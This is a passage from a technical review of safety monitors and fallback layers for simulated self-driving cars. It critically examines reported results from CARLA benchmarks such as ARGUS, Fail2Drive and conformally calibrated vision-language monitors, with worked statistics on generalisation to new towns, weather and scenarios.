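The check for stuck cars can be wrong on slopes. On a steep hill, 20% throttle may not be enough to move a car from standstill within 1.5 seconds, even though nothing is blocking it.

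Buildings can hide a pedestrian or a crossing car until just before a collision. The test by Li and colleagues could not fully show this problem, because the text listed road users from the simulator's records, whether or not the car's cameras could see them. The text also included only road users within 15 metres to either side. A car crossing at 50 km/h travels that distance in about 1.1 seconds, so at a wide, fast junction the warning could come too late even with perfect information.

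### Separating the town from the weather

CARLA's original 2017 benchmark had only two towns, but its design separates the effect of the town from that of the weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models in Town 1 and tested them in four blocks: the training conditions, a new town, new weather, and both together. Xiao and colleagues used the same benchmark and report 25 drives for each weather setting, or 100 drives in each block with familiar weather and 50 in each block with new weather.

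The table shows the share of successful drives for two of the models. One learned by imitating human drivers. The other was a modular system, with separate parts for recognising the road, planning and steering.

| Model and task | Training conditions | New town | New weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with traffic | 83% | 38% | 82% | 42% |
| Modular, with traffic | 77% | 24% | 89% | 44% |
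| Modular, straight empty road | 98% | 92% | 100% | 50% |

For the imitation-trained model, the new town cost 40 points in new weather, nearly as much as the 45 points in familiar weather.

The design also reveals an interaction, which means that the effect of the weather depends on the town:

interaction = (both new − new town) − (new weather − training conditions)

For the modular system on a straight, empty road, this is (50 − 92) − (100 − 98) = −44 points. The new town lowered its success rate by only 6 points and the new weather didn't lower it at all, so a team that tested each change separately would have expected a rate of about 94% with both, but the actual rate was 50%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that the system's perception often failed when the weather was difficult and the surroundings were unfamiliar. A safety monitor could have the same weakness, which only the fourth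 block would reveal.

Small interactions are much harder to measure. The imitation-trained model's interaction was +5 points, but its standard error would be about 11 points even if all drives were independent. The design was large enough to detect an interaction of 44 points but not one of 10.

With only one new town, the benchmark also can't show whether Town 2 is hard because it is new or because it is harder to drive in. Xiao and colleagues trained one model on perfect labels of the road, lane limits, vehicles and pedestrians instead of camera images. On the task with traffic, it succeeded in 92% of drives in Town 1 and 99% in Town 2, while the success rate of their camera-based model dropped from 84% to 54%. Town 2's roads were therefore not the main difficulty. The camera-based model probably failed more often there because it did not recognise unfamiliar scenery. This may not hold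 for towns whose roads differ more than those of Towns 1 and 2.

However, Xiao and colleagues did not fully hold out Town 2. They trained each kind of model five times and chose the run that did best in short driving tests, most of which took place in Town 2. The five runs of their best design, which combined camera images with depth measurements, scored 91, 71, 75, 71 and 77. The run that scored 91 later succeeded in 94% of drives with traffic in the new town and new weather. A typical run would probably have done worse.

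### Two new towns at clear noon

A more recent study separated training from testing more strictly. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained driving models in Town05 and Town06 and tested them in Town03 and Town04. They used only the training towns to choose which version to test. All drives were without traffic and in CARLA's clear noon weather. Each test town had six routes. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and ran 60 drives per town with each trained version.

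The paper's new method trained the model to predict the content of future images and to ignore signs of which training town it was in. It succeeded in 36.6% of drives in Town03 (95% interval 30.5 to 42.7) and 85.6% in Town04 (84.0 to 87.2). A simpler method, which randomly varied the brightness and sharpness of the training images, succeeded in 29.5% of drives in Town03 and 80.0% in Town04. Success rates differed much more between the two towns than between the methods, so a team that tested in only one of these towns would reach a conclusion about whether the models transfer well that depended on which town it chose.

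The routes differ even more, as their success rates show:

| Town and method | Route 0 | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Route 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town03, new method | 69% | 55% | 61% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
| Town03, varied images | 98% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Town04, new method | 40% | 98% | 89% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Town04, varied images | 96% | 96% | 0% | 92% | 100% | 98% |

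In Town04, the new method gained 89 points on one route, lost 56 on another and made almost no difference on the other four. Khanzada and Kwon report an average gain of 5.6 points with an interval of 4.5 to 6.7, which covers only the variation between training runs. If the six routes are treated as a sample of the town's roads, the interval runs from about −43 to 54 points. In Town03, each drive used a route picked at random with equal chances, so the town's result should be close to the average across routes. That average is 43% for the new method, but the reported result is 36.6%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

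Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that their study excludes traffic, pedestrians and changes in weather, and compares only closely related driving models. The models also received no navigation commands, so at a junction they could not know which way the route went. Some failures may therefore be wrong guesses about the route rather than poor driving, and a direction-conflict monitor would have had no command to compare with the path.

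The main results also cover only the two new towns. They don't include success rates for Town05 and Town06, so they have no equivalent of the 2017 benchmark's first block. The low score in Town03 could mean that the models transfer badly to it, or that they would have done poorly on its routes even after training there.

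## One safety layer tested with several driving models

A safety layer faces only the situations its driving model gets the car into, so its results can change with the model even on the same roads. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one safety layer with three driving models on 240 CARLA routes, and then with a fourth system. They report that the layer raised the driving score by 150.30% on average. Most of that percentage comes from 20 routes with scores near zero, but the gain on the other 220 was also large.

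### How ARGUS takes over and returns control

ARGUS checks for three hazards: a coming collision, a stop sign or red light that the car is about to run, and a car standing still where it has no reason to stop. It uses an overhead map of the surroundings, which a neural network called BEVFormer builds from several cameras.

ARGUS first predicts the next three seconds, or 60 simulation frames. For the car itself, it uses the steering and acceleration in the driving model's latest plan. It estimates other vehicles' steering and acceleration by comparing the last two maps, and assumes pedestrians keep walking in the same direction at the same speed.

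ARGUS then draws a box around each road user. Small errors grow over three seconds, so it gradually enlarges the boxes, up to 130% of actual size for the car itself and 200% for other vehicles. Pedestrians get a box 50% larger than they are. If the car's box overlaps another in a future frame, ARGUS predicts a collision in that frame.

A single prediction doesn't cause a takeover. ARGUS records a 1 if it predicts a collision no later than the one it predicted a frame earlier, and a 0 otherwise. If the predicted collision keeps moving further into the future, the driving model is probably already avoiding it. ARGUS stores the last five results in a buffer and takes over when four of them are 1. In this invented example, that happens at frame 105:

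| Frame | Predicted collision | Result | Last five results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 101 | Frame 150 | 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 102 | Frame 150 | 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 103 | Frame 152 | 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 104 | Frame 151 | 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 105 | Frame 151 | 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 |

At 20 frames a second, the takeover comes 0.2 seconds after the first prediction and 2.3 seconds before the predicted collision.

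The fallback plans a new path around stationary obstacles. It sets the speed with a formula for following the car ahead, and treats stop signals and anything the car might hit as cars ahead. Its target speed is 72% of the speed limit.

While the fallback drives, ARGUS keeps checking the driving model's plans. It returns control to the model after 20 safe results in a row, which takes one second. If the plans become safe at frame 130 and stay safe, the model regains control at frame 149. ARGUS also counts a car standing still outside a stop zone as unsafe, so a fallback that has stopped for a pedestrian must get the car moving again before the model can regain control.

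This timing may not hold in a real car. With camera input, checking one frame took 365 milliseconds on average, mostly because of BEVFormer. A frame lasts 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so either the simulator waited for the result or ARGUS skipped frames. Wang and colleagues point out that ARGUS is faster than UniAD, one of the driving models, which needs about 535 milliseconds per frame. But on the same computer in a real car, four dangerous results would take about 1.5 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres in that time.

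### A 150% gain, mostly from scores near zero

The test used Bench2Drive's 220 short routes, each with one staged hazard, and the 20 validation routes from CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, each about 12 km long. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper about a driving model, the Bench2Drive routes cover 44 types of scenario, 23 weather settings and 12 towns. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) report in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that the leaderboard routes are all in Town13 and have around 100 scenarios each.

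The three driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, are neural networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. The researchers tested each one alone, with ARGUS using BEVFormer's map, and with ARGUS using a perfect map from the simulator. The table shows the driving scores.

| Routes and driving model | Alone | ARGUS, cameras | ARGUS, perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, TCP | 39.28 | 60.18 | 64.72 |
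| Bench2Drive, UniAD | 44.62 | 68.61 | 75.90 |
| Bench2Drive, VAD | 43.31 | 66.98 | 71.51 |
| Leaderboard, TCP | 0.84 | 1.56 | 2.03 |
| Leaderboard, UniAD | 0.50 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Leaderboard, VAD | 0.37 | 1.60 | 2.09 |

With cameras, ARGUS raised the score by an average of 53.88% on Bench2Drive and 246.72% on the leaderboard routes. The 150.30% is the average of these two percentages. The gains were 22.9 points on Bench2Drive and 1.2 points on the leaderboard routes. If each of the 240 routes counts equally, the average score rose from about 39 to 60, a gain of 54%.

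The leaderboard result is weak evidence about safety because no version of the car got far enough to face most of the hazards. UniAD completed 2% of each route alone and 9% with ARGUS, or roughly 250 metres and 1.2 km. It is also easy to raise scores on these routes without driving better. The driving model TransFuser++ scored 0.96 when Zimmerlin and colleagues let it keep driving, completing 69% of the distance, and 5.10 when they made it stop after about 1.5 km.

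The Bench2Drive gain is much more convincing. UniAD completed 31 of the 220 routes without an infraction on its own and 87 with ARGUS, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues say they ran every experiment five times and report averages. But every success rate they give for Bench2Drive corresponds to a whole number of routes, while an average over five runs would usually include a fraction of a route. The figures may therefore come from single runs, or the repeats may have been nearly identical.

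The fourth system was Apollo, an open-source driving system with separate modules instead of one neural network. With ARGUS, its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 37.16 to 60.56. With REDriver, an earlier safety layer made for Apollo, it reached 52.44. On the leaderboard routes, ARGUS raised the score from 0.74 to 1.96. So ARGUS can work with a driving model of a different design, although Apollo started from a similarly low score.

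### Violations prevented and takeovers in time

Wang and colleagues report that ARGUS prevented 64.38% of violations. This figure averages the reductions in collisions, ignored stop signals and stalling on each of the two route sets, so it gives rare stop-sign violations the same weight as the much more frequent collisions. On Bench2Drive, collisions fell by 51%, from an average of 9.9 to 4.8 per kilometre.

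Even the 51% probably overstates how many staged hazards the car got through without a collision, because it is a rate per kilometre and the cars drove further with ARGUS. TCP, for instance, completed 52% of the average route alone and 72% with the layer. Multiplying each collision rate by the distance driven gives a reduction in collisions per route of about 27% for TCP, 34% for VAD and 44% for UniAD. Without ARGUS, some cars may have avoided a collision only because they got stuck before reaching the hazard.

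To judge the monitor separately, the researchers counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. Precision is the share of takeovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of violations that had a takeover before them. With cameras, the averages were 0.639 and 0.942. The researchers combined them in the F3 score, which gives far more weight to recall:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

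This gives an F3 score of 10 × 0.639 × 0.942 / (5.751 + 0.942) = 0.899. The score is high even though 36% of takeovers were unnecessary. In another experiment, a version that took over after a single dangerous result had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.3, meaning that seven in ten takeovers were unnecessary. Its F3 score was still 0.811.

A takeover counts as correct even if the car then crashes, so a recall of 0.942 also doesn't mean that ARGUS prevented 94% of violations. About half of the collisions per kilometre remained, so the limiting factor seems to be the fallback or the time it has to act, rather than detection. On ten Bench2Drive routes, UniAD scored 83.6 with the full fallback but 52.9 with a version that used only the basic car-following formula.

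The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers identified the necessary takeovers. If a takeover prevents a crash, CARLA has no crash to record. The researchers could have taken the times of violations from runs without ARGUS, but that would only work if the traffic behaved the same way in both runs.

### Perceived and perfect surroundings

ARGUS drove all 240 routes both with a perfect map and with the map BEVFormer builds from cameras, so the effect of BEVFormer's errors can be measured separately. On Bench2Drive, ARGUS gained 28.3 points with the perfect map and 22.9 with cameras, keeping about 80% of the improvement. Toledo's M4PC kept only about 30% with cameras. This may be because ARGUS mainly needs positions and speeds, while M4PC's rules depend on finer details of lanes and traffic lights.

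Wang and colleagues report an average difference of only 2.91 points between the two versions. That average includes the leaderboard routes, where all scores were too low to differ much. On Bench2Drive alone, the difference was 5.4 points.

The loss also depended strongly on the hazard. On routes that required overtaking, TCP and VAD each succeeded 20% of the time, both alone and with camera-based ARGUS. With the perfect map, TCP succeeded 33% of the time and VAD 44%. On emergency-braking routes, the camera version worked nearly as well as the version with the perfect map. The average loss is therefore a poor estimate for towns with many blocked lanes.

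Overtaking may be harder because the car must judge the speed of traffic in the next lane. The project's web page, *Argus*, gives BEVFormer's average speed error as about 0.8 metres per second. Over three seconds, that error adds up to 2.4 metres, about as much as doubling the size of a 4.5-metre car adds at each end.

Even with perfect information, cars using the safety layer had about four collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive. Yet the researchers state a formal guarantee that, with accurate perception and dynamics, the car is either safe or becomes safe one frame after a necessary takeover. The collisions suggest that some of the guarantee's assumptions do not hold even in the simulator. For example, other cars can brake or turn differently from ARGUS's prediction, and the buffer delays the fallback.

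### How much the 12 towns and 23 weather settings show

If the spreads assumed for the single-town tests also apply here, 220 routes split equally among 12 towns give a standard error of √(36/12 + 400/220), or 2.2 points. If two of the towns supplied 70% of the routes, it would be about 3.3 points. Both are small compared with a gain of 22.9, so the layer almost certainly helps these driving models on average across Bench2Drive's towns.

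However, all three driving models trained on Bench2Drive's own data, which covers the same 12 towns and 23 weather settings, so they were not tested in new towns. Zimmerlin and colleagues call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark for this reason. For the leaderboard routes, they strongly recommend keeping Town13 out of the training data, but Bench2Drive's training data includes it. BEVFormer may have trained on the same images, in which case the camera-based monitor was not tested in new towns either. In a new town, the driving model could make different mistakes, and BEVFormer could miss more of the road users involved.

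The researchers chose the buffer sizes and thresholds on a small calibration set from Bench2Drive. They don't say how large it was or whether it contained any of the 220 test routes. They later tested other settings on Dev10, a set of ten official routes that *ReasonPlan* (2025) says were selected to be challenging and representative, with little variation between runs. The chosen setting scored 83.6 on Dev10 with UniAD, while the other buffer settings scored 64.6 to 80.6.

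This overlap can't explain the main result. Even if tuning had raised the score on ten test routes by 20 points each, the average over all 220 would have risen by only 0.9 points. The more serious problem is that all the routes come from the same benchmark, so the test doesn't show whether the settings work for scenario types not used in calibration. The error rates from Dev10 are also very imprecise. They are consistent with a sample of only six hazards, and even if all six were caught, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 39%.

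For towns and weather, the paper reports only p-values from paired t-tests (4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, respectively), without results for individual towns or weather settings. These p-values show that the average improvement is unlikely to be zero, but a layer could do harm in two towns out of 12 and still have a very low p-value.

The p-values could be more informative if the paper explained which results the researchers paired. If they compared 12 town averages, a p-value as low as 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean that the gain varied little between towns, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If they compared 23 weather averages, the other p-value would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is more than the average gain, so the layer could have made driving worse in some weather. If they compared individual routes, the p-values don't show how much the effect varied between towns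 or weather conditions.

The fallback has a weakness on wet roads that probably would not have appeared in any of the 23 weather settings, because the simulated rain may not have made the road slippery. Its speed formula includes a braking value of 20 m/s², about five times the deceleration possible on a wet road. Where the limit is 90 km/h, a car travelling at 56 km/h doesn't start slowing for a stationary vehicle until the car is 25 metres from it. At that speed, the car can stop in about 16 metres on a dry road but needs 32 metres on a wet one.

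### How a better driving model can make the car less safe

ARGUS helped all three driving models, but not equally. When driving alone, TCP failed on 188 Bench2Drive routes and UniAD on 189. With ARGUS and cameras, failures fell by 21% for TCP and 30% for UniAD. Both models had the same monitor and fallback, so perhaps UniAD's mistakes were easier to correct.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied the effect of improving a driving model while leaving its monitor unchanged. They saved five versions of a driving model during its training in CARLA and combined each one with the same LiDAR-based emergency braking. Each version drove from 150 starting points in one city at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per version.

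The researchers first let each version drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so an earlier false alarm could not prevent the hazard from arising. However, the test could not detect crashes caused by unnecessary braking.

With twice the normal number of vehicles, version 2 crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the monitor prevented 75% of those crashes. Version 5 was a better driver and crashed only 0.51 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented only 60% of its crashes. With the monitor, the crash rates were:

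- Version 2: 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.17 per kilometre
- Version 5: 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20 per kilometre

The better driving model therefore crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. This can happen if training removes many hazards that the monitor handles well and adds some that it handles badly. The table shows one way to produce these crash rates, using an invented split between easy and hard hazards. The monitor prevents 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. All numbers in the table are per 1,000 km.

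| | Version 2: hazards | Version 2: crashes | Version 5: hazards | Version 5: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as a stopped car ahead | 552 | 55 | 306 | 31 |
| Hard, such as a car cutting in from the side | 138 | 117 | 204 | 173 |
| Total | 690 | 172 | 510 | 204 |

If training had removed only easy hazards and left the hard ones unchanged, the monitor would have caught a smaller share of hazards, but the car would still have become safer. The total rises only because version 5 gets into more hard situations than version 2.

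The drop from 75% to 60% is probably real, but the 18% increase in crashes is less certain. Even if all 600 runs at this level of traffic had ended in a crash without the monitor, the 95% interval would run from about 4% fewer crashes to 45% more. Version 5 also did worse than version 2 at the other three levels of traffic, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the trips were the same. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their driving models were immature and crashed far more often than cars on the road do.

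A team that measured the monitor only with version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 with the monitor, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174. The monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the version of the driving model it is used with. A safety layer's effect can also change when the same model receives new inputs. For example, the layer with the direction-conflict monitor made little difference to LMDrive's score with standard instructions but seemed to lower it when the model received causal narration.

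### Strong driving models have more to lose

On their own, the three neural driving models in the ARGUS test scored between 39 and 45 on Bench2Drive. Much better models already existed. Zimmerlin and colleagues report 84.21 for TransFuser++, which completed 148 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Their rule-based planner PDM-Lite, which gets its information from the simulator, scored 97.02 and completed 203.

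When a driving model is strong, a safety layer has fewer failures to correct and more successful drives to spoil. Suppose ARGUS rescues 31% of the routes the driving model would fail and spoils 10% of those it would complete, for example by taking over unnecessarily and getting stuck. These invented rates roughly reproduce the result for UniAD, and the table applies them to the two stronger systems.

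| | Successes alone | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 31 | 59 | 3 | +56 |
| TransFuser++ | 148 | 22 | 15 | +7 |
| PDM-Lite | 203 | 5 | 20 | −15 |

Wang and colleagues couldn't reliably measure how often the layer spoils a successful route, because their driving models had so few successful routes. A team that replaces UniAD with a stronger model would need to drive the same routes with and without the layer again, and count rescued and spoiled routes separately. It should also record the type of each remaining crash, since the total can fall even when crashes from hazards the layer can't handle increase.

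## Monitors facing scenarios left out of calibration

The ARGUS test used the same kinds of staged hazard that its neural driving models had trained on. On the road, a car also meets hazards that are new to both the driving model and the monitor, even in a familiar town and good weather. For example, a monitor calibrated only on braking cars may not react to a deer.

### Familiar routes and altered copies

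*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a CARLA benchmark released in April 2026, measures how driving models cope with such surprises. It has 100 pairs of routes, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. The familiar route uses a standard CARLA scenario or none at all, and the altered route changes one thing, such as having an animal cross the road instead of a pedestrian. Any difference in the results should therefore come from that change.

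The altered routes cover 17 scenario families in four categories. The table shows the average drop in performance for the four best learned driving models in each category. Performance here is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the percentage of routes completed without an infraction.

| Category | Example of an altered route | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Roadworks beside the road that need no reaction | 4% |
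| Slowing and stopping | A car ahead brakes with its brake lights off | 7% |
| Steering around obstacles | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | 34% |
| New behaviour | An obstacle blocks the whole road, so the car has to wait | 54% |

The seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested had success rates that were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on altered routes than on familiar ones. TransFuser++ succeeded on 78.5% of familiar routes and 61.1% of altered ones, and SimLingo on 79.3% and 55.0%. A rule-based planner that the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes can be completed.

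Some of the failures suggest that the models had learned patterns specific to CARLA rather than what an obstacle is. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from roadworks, TransFuser++ no longer avoided them at all. In another family of scenarios, a wall stands across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four of the best models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose LiDAR can detect a wall whatever is printed on it. A monitor trained on the same standard scenarios could miss the same hazards. Perception Simplex would probably do better, since its detector doesn't need to identify objects.

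The 54% fall is hard to interpret because, in three of the four families in that category, the familiar route has no staged hazard. If a car drives well on an empty road and then hits a wall on the same road, it may have failed because walls are unfamiliar or because an empty road is easier. These pairs also can't show whether a monitor's miss rate changes, since the familiar route has no staged hazard to miss.

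All 200 routes in Fail2Drive are in Town13, and none of its 17 scenario families is a change of weather, so it tests new events but not new towns or weather.

### How conformal calibration sets a threshold

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor calibrated on Fail2Drive scenarios. The monitor uses conformal calibration, a way of choosing an alarm threshold that guarantees a limit on the miss rate if one assumption holds.

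The team first collects planned paths that led to a collision. For each of them, the monitor estimates the probability p that the path is unsafe, and the path's score is 1 − p. A high score means that the monitor was wrongly confident. If the team accepts a miss rate of a and has n unsafe examples, it sorts their scores and sets

threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. During driving, the monitor raises an alarm whenever 1 − p is no higher than the threshold.

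With 19 unsafe examples and a = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If a new unsafe path is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The monitor misses it only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Marques and colleagues had 856 unsafe examples for this step, and 857 × 0.9 = 771.3, so they used the 772nd smallest score.

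This argument does not depend on how good the monitor is. A poor monitor gets the same guarantee, but it has to raise false alarms on many safe paths to meet it, and the formula does not limit how many.

Calibrating separately on unsafe examples is important because only 15% of the 5,606 calibration frames were unsafe. If a single threshold had to be right for 90% of all frames, a monitor could meet that target by judging every safe frame correctly and flagging only about a third of the unsafe ones.

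The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 856 independent examples, the true share of unsafe paths flagged would usually be within two percentage points of 90%. With nine examples, the fewest for which the formula gives a threshold at a = 0.1, there would be a 5% chance that the true miss rate was above 28%.

### When the new example is different

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from the same roads, weather and traffic satisfy this assumption. A new town or new weather can violate it, because the new scores may tend to rank near the top.

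Suppose a team calibrates a monitor on a dry city grid and gets a threshold of 0.70, so that 10% of unsafe paths score higher and go unnoticed. Fog then makes pedestrians harder to see, and the score of every unsafe path rises by 0.1. If 15% of unsafe paths scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on the dry grid, these now exceed the threshold too, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 25%. The team needs unsafe examples from the fog, because even ten times as many examples from the dry grid would only locate the same threshold more precisely.

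A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a particular kind of scenario. Suppose three kinds of scenario are equally common, and a monitor flags 99% of unsafe paths in two of them and 71% in the third. It flags about 90% overall. In a town where the third kind is more common, it will miss a larger share of unsafe paths, even though the individual scenarios are no different.

### A vision-language model as the monitor

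Marques and colleagues draw the planned path on the front camera image and ask a vision-language model whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning causes a collision. The researchers tried two openly available models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, without retraining either.

The models' own answers missed most of the unsafe paths. Qwen flagged 4.6% of them and Cosmos 39.1%. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before it answers, to estimate the probability of a collision.

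The researchers also let the threshold vary from scene to scene. Their method compresses the inner state to two coordinates, so that similar scenes lie close together. It then sets a local threshold for each new scene from labelled examples, giving nearby ones more weight. This step alone has no guarantee, so they added a conformal correction. They calculated how far each of the 856 unsafe examples lay above or below its local threshold, took the 772nd smallest of these differences, and added it to every local threshold.

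The data came from SimLingo driving in three Fail2Drive scenario families, in which a car ahead brakes hard, pedestrians walk along the road, or a wall blocks the road. The 90 episodes contained 40,455 frames and covered 30 scenario identities, meaning particular staged events. Episodes of the same identity used different random seeds. All episodes of an identity went either to the final test or to the earlier steps.

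| Use | Frames | Unsafe frames |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier and setting local thresholds | 19,528 | 2,615 |
| Conformal correction | 5,606 | 856 |
| Final test | 15,321 | 2,489 |

The next table shows the share of unsafe frames flagged in the final test and the false-alarm rate as a share of safe frames.

| Version | Qwen: flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
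|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Same correction for safe and unsafe frames | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| No local thresholds | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full monitor | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full monitor came close to the 90% target with both models, but the guarantee doesn't explain this result, because the version without local thresholds has the same guarantee for unsafe paths and fell about ten points short. Exchangeability evidently failed between the calibration and test scenarios, although all came from the same three families and took place in the same town.

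It is also doubtful that the local thresholds made the monitor better at distinguishing safe paths from unsafe ones. If the danger scores of safe and unsafe frames follow normal distributions with the same spread, the simpler version could flag 89.6% and 88.4% of unsafe frames with a more sensitive threshold, at false-alarm rates of about 47% and 43%. Those false-alarm rates are slightly lower than the full monitor's, so the local thresholds may mainly have reduced misses by raising more false alarms.

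With Qwen, the full monitor raised about 8,900 alarms in the test, and about a quarter of them were for unsafe paths. A car that braked at every alarm would make little progress. Marques and colleagues point out that the calibrated monitor could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe" in about a third of all frames. They say a car could respond to these frames with a different recovery policy. Slowing down might be one. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether any response would have prevented a collision.

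The method can check paths from any driving model, but all its calibration examples came from SimLingo. Another model would plan different dangerous paths, which would also break exchangeability.

### Splitting by scenario rather than by frame

The 90 episodes have about 450 frames each, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If Marques and colleagues had held out the same share of frames at random, 86% of the test frames would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the calibration data. A monitor could then have done well by memorising scenes. They prevented this by keeping whole identities apart, which was one of the strengths of the test.

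The frames within each set are still not independent, as the researchers acknowledge. If the identities had similar numbers of frames, the conformal correction used only about four identities and the final test about eleven. More frames of the same identity, like repeated runs of one route, add little independent information, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 856.

In the extreme case, all unsafe frames of an identity would behave alike, and the 856 examples would count as four independent ones. The formula would then require the fifth smallest of four scores, which does not exist, so the monitor could keep its guarantee only by raising an alarm at every path. The true number of independent examples must lie between four and 856, but the paper gives no estimate.

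The final test has the same problem. If the share of unsafe frames flagged had a standard deviation of 15 points across identities, the standard error over eleven identities would be about 4.5 points. A monitor that flags 82% of unsafe paths in the long run could then score 89.6% on this test.

What a test can establish depends on the largest unit that the team keeps out of calibration:

| Held out | What a good result supports |
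|---|---|
| Random frames | The monitor works on images nearly identical to those it has seen |
| Whole episodes | It works when the same event repeats with different traffic |
| Whole identities | It works on new examples of known kinds of hazard |
| Whole families | It works on at least some new kinds of hazard |
| Whole towns or weather settings | It works in at least some new surroundings |

Marques and colleagues held out identities, so the monitor was tested on new walls after learning from other walls. They could use the same data to test a new family of hazards by training and calibrating on braking cars and pedestrians, testing on walls, and then repeating this with each of the other two families held out. Three results would be too few to estimate performance on new families in general, but a large drop in any of them would be informative. The paper reports only averages over the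 three families, so the monitor may already do much worse on one of them.

The same rule should apply to every choice made with the data. The researchers say that their results are sensitive to the settings of the local step, but they don't explain how they chose them. If they compared several settings on the test identities, the 89.6% is partly a result of tuning.

### Adjusting the threshold during the drive

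A monitor could also correct its threshold as conditions change. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used adaptive conformal prediction for this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their monitor predicts the car's next five positions and the smallest safety margin along the way, where the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is below a buffer. Five steps later, it compares the prediction with the actual margin to check whether it overestimated by more than the buffer.

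The size of the buffer depends on a number d, which starts at the target error rate of 0.1. A lower d means a larger buffer and more alarms. After each check, the monitor sets

new d = old d + 0.005 × (0.1 − error)

where error is 1 if the overestimate was larger than the buffer and 0 if not. Each error lowers d by 0.0045, and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error. If errors become more frequent, d keeps falling and the buffer grows. Over a long enough drive, the error rate must settle at 10%, whatever the weather or town does to the predictions.

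The guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average error rate. With these settings, the paper's formula limits the difference between the actual and target error rates to 181 divided by the number of steps. The longest runs in the first of the two test cases had 200 steps, which gives a limit of about 90 percentage points, too loose to rule out much. The limit falls to five points after about 3,600 steps. That takes six minutes at ten steps a second, and a rain shower may end before then.

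The guarantee also weights all moments equally, so the errors allowed by the 10% limit could all fall in the few seconds before collisions. Marques and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on unsafe examples alone. A monitor can't easily calibrate this way during a drive, because it would first need enough unsafe examples, and a working fallback prevents the collisions that would supply them.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a small simulated racing car in a corridor and on a car on a two-lane race track. In the corridor, they removed some of the car's 21 LiDAR rays or added noise. On the track, the controller was trained with one other car and then tested with up to five. In the most severe conditions, they also retrained the monitor's predictor on cases from the new conditions that it had predicted badly. In each cell, the first number is the share of safety violations the monitor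 predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Change | Fixed conformal buffer | Adaptive buffer | Adaptive buffer and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR rays missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Strong LiDAR noise | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Up to five other cars | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With missing rays, adapting the buffer did not change the share of violations predicted, and nearly all the improvement came from retraining. In the other two cases, the adaptive buffer found more violations but also produced more false alarms. A retrained monitor has already seen the new conditions, so the last column shows how well it can learn a changed environment, not how well it works when it first encounters one. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a camera in fog can't provide.

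For the fixed buffer, Lin and colleagues took only one random sample from each calibration run to keep the examples independent, which left them with few examples. The dataset sizes they report imply about 61 for the corridor and 10 for the race track. With ten examples and a 10% target, the formula returns the highest score.

### A larger gain on altered routes

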